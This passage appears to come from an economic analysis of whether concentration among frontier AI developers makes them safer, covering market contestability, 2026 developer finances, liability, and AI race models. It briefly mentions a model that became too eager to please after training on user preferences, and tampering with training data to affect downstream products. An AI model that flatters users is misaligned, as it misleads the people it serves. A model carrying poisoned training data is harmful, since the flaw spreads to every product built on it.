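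According to Goldstein and Salib, the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make a similar argument about costs and add that a growing developer collects more user data, which it can use to improve its model and attract more users. Narechania and Sitaraman want the government to act before a monopoly forms, for example by regulating prices, financing competitors or building a public alternative.

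At first, the market developed more like the ping-pong example. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of later work by Korinek and Vipra, counts 14 companies that had produced models better than the original GPT-4 by October 2024. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92 percent, and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. Korinek and Vipra still thought the market could tip toward one or a few developers. Users might stay with the system they knew, and a leader might use its own AI to build the next model faster than its rivals could.

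### Why followers can catch up cheaply

Goldstein and Salib think proponents of the natural-monopoly argument overlook how cheaply a developer can copy what the leader did a few months earlier. They cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given ability every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million a year from now and $125 million two years from now.

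Goldstein and Salib also point out that capability rises slowly with computing power. If a model's error rate is proportional to its training computation raised to the power of −0.05, a model trained with a tenth as much computation makes only about 12 percent more errors. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model well ahead of GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of developing the method. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out such costs too, and that others can now reuse DeepSeek's method.

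Their other main argument is that a large user base matters less than it did. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the correct ones. This requires well-designed problems, which a developer can create without users. Training heavily on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became too eager to please.

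This is a good reply to the argument from user data, but reinforcement learning may replace one barrier with another. Vipra and Korinek noted that developers need more computing power when they generate their own training material. The developers with the most money would then keep an advantage because they can afford more of it.

A model that is almost as good as the best one may be a poor substitute for it on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time completes a hundred-step task without error 61 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds only 37 percent of the time. Customers with long tasks might pay much more for the better model, even though the two would look nearly equal on a test of single steps.

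### How long a lead lasts

Much of the competition from followers comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long these models take to match scores that proprietary models have already reached. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

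Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly reports that in September 2026 the best open-weight model was three points behind the proprietary leader on an independent index and cost 60 percent as much. Mozilla promotes open software, but it also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail by about four months on average. Mozilla found that both kinds of model could handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but only proprietary models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. So at any given time, a leader can charge a high price mainly for the hardest work.

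The value of a lead depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion training a model it will replace after a year. The model earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a follower matches it, and $0.25 billion a month after that.

| Months before a follower catches up | Earnings above running costs | Left after training costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $5.25 billion | −$0.75 billion |
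| 4 | $6 billion | 0 |
| 6 | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 12 | $12 billion | $6 billion |

These amounts are invented, but they show why a month or two matters so much. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) also estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by nearly half each quarter. A developer can therefore earn little from what its models could do last year.

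Customers can often switch easily to another company's models. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* describes a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, most of whom reported using several companies' models at once. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, open-weight models could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's sales grow fast. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing twice as much text each day as OpenAI's service for software developers had at the end of March.

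Large customers may be slower to leave, because a company that has built its software around one model must retest that software before changing supplier. A trailing developer may therefore match the leader's benchmark scores well before it can win the leader's customers. PitchBook (2026) counts more than 1,000 customers that pay Anthropic over $1 million a year.

### How safety expectations affect entry

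A newcomer may also have an advantage if people expect less of it. Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt model this possibility in *Safety vs. Performance* (2025). In the model, an established company risks damage to its reputation unless its AI is safe enough, and making the AI safe somewhat reduces its performance. A new company can avoid such damage more easily, so it can concentrate on performance and compete with much less training data.

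A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. The incumbent has unlimited data, so its model makes no mistakes, but for safety it refuses 5 percent of legitimate requests. The entrant's model fails on 100/√*n* percent of requests, where *n* is the number of training examples in thousands. If the entrant refuses nothing, it needs 400,000 examples to match the incumbent. If it has to refuse 4 percent of requests, it can fail on only another 1 percent, which takes 10 million examples. If it has to refuse 5 percent, like the incumbent, it can never fully catch up.

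Expecting less care from newcomers makes a market more contestable but puts the more careful developer at a disadvantage. Applying the same rule to every developer would remove the newcomers' advantage and make the incumbent's profits more secure. The rule's fixed costs could also deter small entrants. A compulsory test costing $50 million would take 0.5 percent of sales from a developer that sells $10 billion, and half from one that sells $100 million.

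### What the leading developers earn

Anthropic disclosed its finances in the autumn of 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But its costs rose faster than its sales, turning an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought on short-term contracts. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth, which would otherwise have been about $6 billion.

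OpenAI was much further from making a profit. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts revenue at $10 billion. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report that also gives OpenAI's margins. The margins below exclude stock-based pay for both companies, and Anthropic's also exclude charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

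| | Revenue, second quarter | Revenue, third quarter | Adjusted margin, second quarter | Adjusted margin, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | 19% | 15% |
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | −150% | −109% |

Even Anthropic's positive margin does not mean that it earned a rent. Its adjusted profit for the third quarter was about $2.5 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion from investors. If they required 10 percent a year, their return would be $3.5 billion a quarter, more than the adjusted profit. However, the accounts may understate Anthropic's position because they treat research on future models as a current cost, and some of that spending could be an investment in a stronger market position later.

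Anthropic still had plenty of organizational slack. Mowshowitz puts its funds at $131 billion, nearly as much as it had raised. Anthropic could fund a lot of slow research with that money, but most of it came from investors who expect growth, and very little came from secure profits.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of these commitments fall due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of sales at the third-quarter rate. About $214 billion of the total is in deals that are conditional or that Anthropic may be able to end. Some of the other contracts require payment even if Anthropic does not use the computing power. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 percent of its revenue came from customers who pay by usage and can cut back quickly.

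These contracts make computing costs more like sunk costs. A developer that rents computers by the month can stop paying when it leaves the market, much as an airline can move its aircraft. A developer with a 15-year contract would have to find someone else to use the computers. That might be easy while demand is high. When Anthropic's business grew faster than planned, it rented a data center from Elon Musk, whose company competes with it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*). But if demand for AI fell, many developers would want to get rid of capacity at the same time.

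High computing prices also suggest that some of the rent from AI goes to suppliers. The chipmaker Nvidia's revenue rose 106 percent in the quarter to July 2026, according to The Information. High customer spending on AI does not give developers a secure source of research funds if they pass most of the money on to chipmakers and data-center owners.

Market positions have changed quickly too. Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear leader in mid-2023. Anthropic overtook it in business customers in April 2026, according to payment data in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OODA Loop reports that Anthropic also passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue soon afterwards. Anthropic's growth then slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent a quarter, partly, according to Mowshowitz, because several of its models disappointed customers while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.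 In November the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, first. Goldstein and Salib note that Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI have also plausibly had the best model at times in recent years.

The market still appears concentrated. Frazier (2026) estimates in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* that OpenAI has about 60 percent of consumer AI services. That share alone adds 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, twice the level at which the Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated. Yet OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in.

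### Developers with another source of profit

Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI revenue and on investors who expect more of it. Google DeepMind's parent company had passed $400 billion in annual revenue by early 2026, most of it from other businesses. A parent company that earns $100 billion a year can cover a $10 billion loss on AI and keep nine-tenths of its profit. OpenAI had an operating loss of more than $10 billion in the third quarter alone, and it has no profitable parent to cover it.

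A wealthy parent company makes its AI developer's funding more secure, but it can also keep AI prices low for years, which makes the profits of rival developers less secure. The parent may even gain from giving models away. Amazon sells computing power, so a free model like Ergo can bring it customers. Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and The Information describes the purchase as an attempt to build a counterweight to Anthropic. Cheap models from many developers would help Nvidia by increasing demand for chips and reducing its dependence on a few large buyers.

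Some parent companies own stakes in the developers they compete with. Fortune reported in April 2026 that stakes in Anthropic were the biggest source of profit for both Google and Amazon in the previous quarter, although neither had sold its stake. Google therefore gains if Anthropic becomes more profitable, which could weaken Google's motive to undercut it. A fall in the value of AI companies would also reduce the reported profits of the parents that are supposed to provide stability.

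### What would make the profits secure

As of December 2026, the frontier AI market is concentrated, but its leading independent developers do not have secure profits, so the first premise is wrong as a general rule. Goldstein and Salib think this could last. In one of their scenarios for 2045, four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, but only 1 percent of that, $100 billion, is profit. If one of them spent an extra 1 percent of its revenue on safety research and its rivals did not, it would lose its entire profit.

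A longer lead would make the leader's profits more secure, and a leader might get one by using its own AI to speed up research. If it made 15 months of normal progress in a year while its nearest follower made 12, a three-month lead would become a six-month one, which in the earlier example turns a loss into a profit. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI development. But developers would have to race each other to gain such a lead.

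Leading developers would also stay ahead for longer if companies stopped releasing open-weight models or if governments restricted those models. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. A ban would help a leading developer most if its proprietary rivals were also well behind. Otherwise, it would still have to compete with them on price.

A third possibility is that investors stop covering the losses and some developers fail. The survivors could then raise their prices, and today's losses would have been the cost of reaching a profitable monopoly. But another company could buy a failed developer's models and data centers for much less than they cost to build and use them to compete, so a monopoly formed this way might not last.

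Regulation could secure profits more directly. Vipra and Korinek suggest that the most advanced developers may need rules like those for public utilities, including price limits and safety standards. A regulator could let a developer recover approved research costs through its prices, as AT&T once did. Goldstein and Salib object that no regulator could predict which approaches to AI will work, and that competition is the best way to find out. Their objection is weaker for research that only protects outsiders, since competition does little to reward it.

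## How much of the benefit of safety work a dominant developer captures

The third premise of the case for concentration is that a dominant developer bears more of the harm it could cause, so it spends money on safety. As a hypothetical example, suppose the AI industry is worth $3 trillion, and a serious accident would destroy all of that value and cost outsiders another $30 trillion. A safety project would cut the chance of the accident by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000.

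| | Loss in an accident | Value of the project | Worth $200 million? | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three equal firms | $1 trillion | $100 million | No | No |
| Monopolist | $3 trillion | $300 million | Yes | No |
| Society | $33 trillion | $3.3 billion | Yes | Yes |

If the project costs $200 million, a monopolist will fund it and none of the three firms will do so alone, though they could split the cost if rivals can make and keep such agreements. The premise is therefore partly right. But the monopolist counts only 9 percent of the total loss, compared with 3 percent for each of the three firms. If the project costs $1 billion, nobody will fund it, although society would gain more than three times its cost.

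A developer can be dominant without holding all of the industry's value. One with 60 percent would gain $180 million from the project, so it would turn the project down if it cost $200 million.

The project's value to a firm depends on the firm's profits as well as its market share. If competition reduced the combined value of the three firms to $1.2 trillion, each would have $400 billion to lose, and the project would be worth $40 million to each. The first and third premises therefore support each other, because a firm that expects large profits for years has more reason to avoid an accident that would end them.

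The example assumes that an accident at one developer would ruin them all. Nuclear accidents have had similar effects. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island brought a backlash against the whole US industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks AI developers share a reputation in the same way. If customers instead blamed only the developer responsible and moved to its rivals, the rivals would have no losses, and concentration would no longer have the advantage of making one developer take the whole industry's losses into account.

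The prospect of a government rescue could also weaken the monopolist's motive. Trout points out that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail. If the monopolist expected a rescue to restore half its value, the project would be worth only $150 million to it, and it would no longer pay $200 million for it. A government seems more likely to rescue a developer that the whole economy relies on than one of three developers.

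### Safety knowledge as a public good

Safety knowledge is largely a public good. One developer's use of a testing method doesn't limit anyone else's, and it is hard to stop others from using the method once somebody has published it. In the example, each firm would want its rivals to copy its safety methods, because an accident at a rival would ruin it too. But each would prefer that somebody else paid to develop them.

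Suppose the project costs $90 million and each of the three firms gains $100 million no matter who pays. A firm that was sure nobody else would fund the project would fund it itself and come out $10 million ahead. But a firm that waits while another pays gains the full $100 million.

If the three firms decide at the same time, without consulting one another, and all follow the same strategy, each will fund the project with a probability of about 5 percent. At that probability, a firm can expect to gain $10 million whether it pays or waits, so it has no reason to change its behavior. There is then an 85 percent chance that nobody funds the project. The firms would do better if they all expected a particular one of them to pay. A monopolist has nobody to wait for, so it would fund the project. Concentration therefore has an advantage even for projects that a single competing firm could afford.

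If a safety method helps a developer win customers, however, and rivals can match it within months, the developer has little time to profit from it. Trout expects this to be a serious problem in AI, because safety research mostly produces ideas, which spread more easily than machines do. Safety research also has early costs that do not depend on how much a developer sells, so large firms can spread them over more sales, an advantage that Cohen and Klepper described.

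Trout also doubts that small improvements to existing methods will be enough for more capable systems. If developers need new scientific ideas, more of the benefit will go to firms that did not pay for the research. Even a dominant developer could not keep all of the benefit if foreign developers or makers of open-weight models could use its results.

### Harm to outsiders and limited liability

Most of the loss in the opening example falls on outsiders. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies still do most of their risk management voluntarily, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices compulsory. Courts could also make a developer pay for the harm it causes, but they cannot collect money it does not have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this weakens the incentive to be careful, because someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of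 $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

In the opening example, liability has no effect because the accident already destroys everything the developer is worth. Even if a court ordered the monopolist to pay $30 trillion, the safety project would still be worth only $300 million to it. Liability would matter if the developer had a parent company with another $1 trillion in assets that would survive the accident and that courts could reach. The project would then be worth $400 million to the parent.

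Liability has more effect on smaller accidents. In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that care, and *L* is the harm it would do. The best level of care for society minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

A firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. If it must pay for any harm it causes (strict liability) and is neutral toward risk, it therefore minimizes

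*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

The fewer assets a firm has, the less care it takes, and below a certain level it takes none. A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, gives a stronger incentive to take care because a careful firm owes nothing.

Suppose that spending $60 million on care would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. This prevents $100 million of expected harm, so the care is worthwhile for society. Under strict liability, taking care saves the firm 1 percent of its assets on average, so the firm will pay for it only if its assets exceed $6 billion. Under negligence, taking care saves the firm 2 percent of its assets on average, so $3 billion is enough. Three firms with $2.5 billion each would not pay for care under either rule, but they would under both if they merged into one firm with $7.5 billion, assuming the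 merger did not make the possible accident larger.

This is a good legal argument for larger firms, but a negligence rule works only if a court can tell what proper care would have been. That is difficult in AI, where researchers disagree about which safety methods work. The rule also does little to discourage a firm from starting a dangerous activity, since a firm that takes proper care does not pay for the harm it still causes.

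The benefit of further concentration depends on the size of the accident. Trout judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay damages of $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, and that several smaller developers probably could not. Anthropic has since raised far more money. Merging companies that can already pay $20 billion would not make them take an accident of that size any more seriously. No company could pay $30 trillion, which is about 27 times the combined surplus Trout gives for all US property and casualty insurers.

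Shavell's model counts only a firm's current assets. Trout describes a later model, by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits. If liability is the main threat to a firm's survival, it may take more care than is best for society. If poor profits are the main threat, it may take even less care than Shavell's model predicts, because spending on care makes that kind of failure more likely. Trout thinks many AI start-ups fear falling behind their rivals more than being liable for a rare disaster. This supports the case for secure profits, though they would need to be much more secure than those of today's leading independent developers.

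Shavell also considered several remedies, some of which would affect market structure. A minimum asset requirement would keep small firms out, including some that should be allowed to operate. For instance, a chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of harm but be so unlikely to have an accident that the expected harm is only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude firms that could easily pay for the expected harm.

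Compulsory insurance is easier for a firm to meet, because it has to pay only the premium. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe what a firm does, but can weaken the firm's incentive to be careful if they cannot. In the 1986 paper, Shavell imagines an electric utility with $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If its premium did not depend on safety inspections, the utility might skip inspections that it would have paid for if its own money were at risk. Insurers of AI developers would face the same problem if the insurers could not tell good safety research from bad.

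### Why a monopolist may misjudge what its customers want

A monopolist may provide the wrong amount of safety even when only its customers are at risk. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, studied a monopolist that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. Safety that customers can recognize is one kind of quality.

A monopolist that charges everyone the same price can raise it only by as much as an improvement is worth to its marginal customer, the one who would stop buying if the price rose slightly. The monopolist gains that amount multiplied by the number of customers. Other customers may value the improvement much more, and the gain to society includes this additional value because it is the number of customers multiplied by what the average customer would pay.

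Suppose an AI model has a million careful users, such as medical clinics, and a million casual ones, and costs almost nothing to run.

| | Ordinary model | Safer model | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most a careful user would pay | $90 | $110 | $20 |
| Most a casual user would pay | $60 | $65 | $5 |
| Monopolist's best price | $60 | $65 | |
| Monopolist's revenue | $120 million | $130 million | $10 million |

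The improvement is worth $25 million to the customers but brings the monopolist only $10 million. If it costs $15 million, the monopolist will not make it.

A monopolist can also provide too much safety. If casual users valued the improvement at $20 and careful users at $5, the monopolist could raise its price from $60 to $80 and gain $40 million, although the improvement would be worth only $25 million to customers. Dominance can therefore lead to either too much or too little safety for customers. In AI, the customers who most need a model seem more likely to be the ones who care most about its safety, in which case a monopolist would provide too little.

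A developer can reduce the problem by selling a safer version to clinics at a higher price. A competitor could also enter the market with a model designed for clinics, but a monopolist does not face that threat. To set the right level of quality, a regulator would need to know how much the average customer would pay for it, and Spence points out that a regulator cannot learn this from prices. Spence also suggests that limiting a monopolist to a set rate of return may have some advantages when quality can vary. One likely reason is that such a firm can earn more by investing more capital, including in quality. This incentive may have contributed to the reliability of AT&T's telephone network.

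### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

Many people use AI through products that other companies build on a developer's model. Tsoy studies how one provider of an AI model and several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots, divide the work of making those products safe. The model has four steps:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training data to collect.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
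3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms choose how much to sell, and their total output determines prices, as in the Cournot model.

Accidents cost the downstream firms money, but the provider bears none of this cost directly. A firm's cost per unit is

*a* + *b*/*N*<sup>β</sup>,

where *N* is the effective amount of safety data, *b* is the accident cost that more data could reduce, β is how quickly data reduces it, and *a* covers everything else. The provider's data helps every firm, but a firm's own data suits its product better.

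Firms look ahead to the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backward. When a firm decides how much to spend on safety in the third step, it counts the customers it will take from its rivals in the fourth as a gain. As in the two-firm example in the first section, downstream firms therefore spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. With *m* firms and a substitutability of γ between their products, a small cost reduction is worth

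(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ)

times as much to the firm that makes it as to the whole industry. If γ is 0.8, this comes to 1.7 with two firms and 3.7 with five.

Spending more than is best for industry profit is not necessarily bad, since customers also benefit from lower costs. But Tsoy finds that firms can spend too much even when customers' gains are included. At a substitutability of 0.8, this happens with three or more firms. (The calculation leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, which could justify more spending.)

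The provider, by contrast, invests too little in safety data, because it pays for the data before bargaining and then gets only part of what each firm gains from using the model. With equal bargaining power and a fixed subscription fee, it gets half of that gain. If the usefulness of its data also grows with the square root of the amount, and the firms still collect some data themselves, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would maximize industry profit. The firms would all be better off if they paid it to collect more, but each negotiates separately, so they can't arrange this. The provider invests even less if it charges by usage, because usage fees make the firms use the model less.

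More downstream firms give the provider more customers for the same safety data, so the provider collects more. But each firm sells less and has less to gain from its own data. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to invented values, with the model's starting level of safety data set to 1. It assumes that the accident cost that data can reduce halves when the total amount of safety data doubles.

| Downstream firms | Provider's contribution | Each firm's contribution | Total for each product |
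|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 5.52 | 6.52 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3.96 | 5.21 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 1.57 | 4.07 |
| 20 | 3.59 | 0 | 3.59 |
| 40 | 3.66 | 0 | 3.66 |

Safety falls as the number of firms grows from 2 to 20 because each firm's sales and profits shrink, even though the firms compete to be safer. Once the provider does all the safety work, adding firms makes the product slightly safer, but with these values total safety never returns to its two-firm level.

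This table is about competition among the companies that use an AI model, while the case for concentration is about competition among developers. Tsoy argues that having several providers would lower their fees but leave safety investment unchanged, provided that switching between them is costly. But Tsoy seems to overlook that, in the paper's own formulas, a provider's investment grows with the number of firms it serves. If three providers each served a third of the 20 firms in the table, each provider would collect less data. The firms would make up some of the difference, but the total for each product would fall from 3.59 to 3.04. This is some support for a dominant provider, though the effect is not large.

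Moving existing liability from the downstream firms to the provider would not change safety investment in the model, because the provider would pass the cost on through higher fees. New liability could increase investment, but it would also make the whole business less profitable, which would reduce the incentive to invest.

Because Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, the model cannot show whether a dominant developer would do more to prevent the accident in the opening example.

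### When everyone depends on one model

When Vipra and Korinek suggest that concentration may help developers internalize safety risks, the reason they give is that competition might push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. This is mostly an argument about haste. The advantage in the opening example is different, because a monopolist would count losses that three separate firms would each ignore even if none of them were in a hurry. (Models of AI races often include this effect too, since one developer's accident can harm the others.)

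A monopoly could also reduce harm by charging more and therefore selling less, if the harm from AI grows with its use. This is an inefficient way to improve safety, because the higher price also deters people who would have used AI harmlessly.

Despite these advantages, Vipra and Korinek warn that dependence on one model creates systemic risk, because a single failure could spread through much of the economy. Products built on the model can inherit its errors, and nobody may notice until the products are in wide use. Someone who tampers with the model's training data could affect all of those products at once. The developer could also cut off businesses that cannot operate without the model. And because models sometimes have abilities that nobody trained them to have, it is hard to predict how bad a failure could be.

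Suppose each AI model has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the whole economy relies on one model, a failure costs $9 trillion. If it relies equally on three, the failure of one costs only $1 trillion, because the other two can take over some of its work. These figures assume that the cost grows with the square of the share of the economy affected. If failures are independent, the expected cost is $90 billion a year with one model and about $31 billion with three. A dominant developer would have to cut its model's chance of failure by about two-thirds to match the expected cost in the more competitive market.

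Concentration could also make limited liability a bigger problem. If three developers are worth $1 trillion each, and the failure of one developer's model would cost $1 trillion, each can pay for its own failure. A single developer worth $3 trillion has three times as much to lose, but its failure would do nine times as much harm, and it could pay only a third of that $9 trillion.

The benefit of having several models depends on how different they are. If three developers train on similar data and copy one another's methods, the same flaw may cause all three models to fail together.

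## How the number of competing AI developers affects speed and safety

A developer with a lot to lose from an accident may still rush if a rival is close behind. The fourth premise of the case for concentration is that a developer with fewer rivals rushes less. Researchers can't rerun the AI industry with a different number of developers, so most of the argument for this premise comes from game theory.

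### The first formal model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so being careful slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

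A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

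*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. Each team is less careful when there are more teams, because it is less likely to be the one whose AI gets built.

The table applies the model's formulas to an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
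| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving enmity reduces the figures for three teams to 0, 25 and 32 percent. Other ways of reducing what a team loses when a rival wins would also help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit. If the winner gives away half, and the firms value the causes it supports at 60 percent of their own success, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. The risk with three teams that know everyone's capability then falls from 53 to 38 percent, a larger reduction than removing a team would achieve.

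Adding teams can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the teams know about each other's capability. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. If the teams know everyone's capability, the same change raises the risk from 10 to 22 percent, because the strongest team is more likely to have a close rival.

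Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities could make a race more dangerous. This finding depends partly on their assumption that the team with the slightest lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a model of two competing states. In their formula, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if luck matters a lot (a "decisiveness" of 1) and a 99 percent chance if it matters little (a decisiveness of 10). They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are very decisive. Otherwise, public knowledge mainly reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart in capability.

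In the 2013 model, a team with no rivals wins whatever it does, so it chooses full safety. This result follows directly from the assumptions that the team loses nothing by waiting and that safety only slows it down. A real monopolist would have investors who want their money back, so a lack of rivals alone would not make it perfectly safe.

### When competition turns into a race

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued more generally, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, that testing a system and delaying its release take time and money, and that time is more valuable to a company in a race. In their account, if one company cuts its safety work to move faster, the others expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. They may all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems. This is the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis of Google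 DeepMind described.

This argument holds only if being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about what customers want. Followers in AI often catch up within months, so being first may be worth less than developers think.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make selling unsafe drugs costly. An industry with these protections may not need fewer companies to be safe.

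Askell and colleagues also distinguish between a company that is sure to be first and one that is sure to be the only company. A company that is sure to be first can take its time, and will invest in safety to the extent that regulators, courts and customers reward safety. If it can also keep later competitors out, customers have less influence over it, which would probably weaken but not eliminate its market incentives for safety. This is a problem for the case for concentration, because a monopolist's security lets it ignore complaints as well as slow down.

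Companies may also copy successful rivals without calculating the best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this imitation. Suppose the prize is near, and a careless team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but risks losing everything in a setback. With two teams and a setback risk above 33 percent, everyone does better if all are careful, but carelessness keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78 percent. Adding teams raises the level of risk needed to stop carelessness from spreading, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless team that wins and gets copied.

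Careful teams do better when the prize is far away and teams earn most of their money from products along the way. The number of rivals therefore matters most when companies believe one of them will soon win a very large prize.

### Gan's model of a shared hazard and a private prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan separated two reasons for haste that earlier models had combined. The first is that a catastrophe at any lab in Gan's model destroys the value of every lab, so each lab bears only part of the danger its speed adds. The second is a commercial prize that only one lab can win, and an early lab is more likely to win it.

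The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, devotes another 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A slower lab has more time for safety research before its models reach each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger of the models it already has. With Gan's numbers, the extra safety research usually matters more than the longer exposure.

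Gan calls the reduction in danger from one more month of delay the value of a month. This value is the fall in cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *e* is now the mathematical constant. For example, a 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. A month with a value of 8.3 percent reduces the hazard by 0.083, which lowers the probability to about 73 percent.

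### The hurdle for a month's delay

A lab slows down only if the value of another month is at least as high as its hurdle. The hurdle depends on four quantities:

- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, meaning the cost of being paid a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*<sup>κ</sup>. A κ of 0.075 improves the odds by about 8 percent.
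- π is the prize as a share of everything the labs would be worth after a successful race. If the prize is worth Π and each lab is worth *B* without it, π = Π/(Π + *NB*). Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times *B*, so π is 0.5 with three labs.

Suppose all the labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month earlier:

1. It would be paid a month sooner, which raises its expected payoff by a fraction *r*.
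2. It would be more likely to win the prize, which raises its expected payoff by a further κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.
3. It would add to the danger. If *V* is the value of a month when every lab delays together, one lab's month is worth only *V*/*N*, because only one *N*th of the hazard comes from its models.

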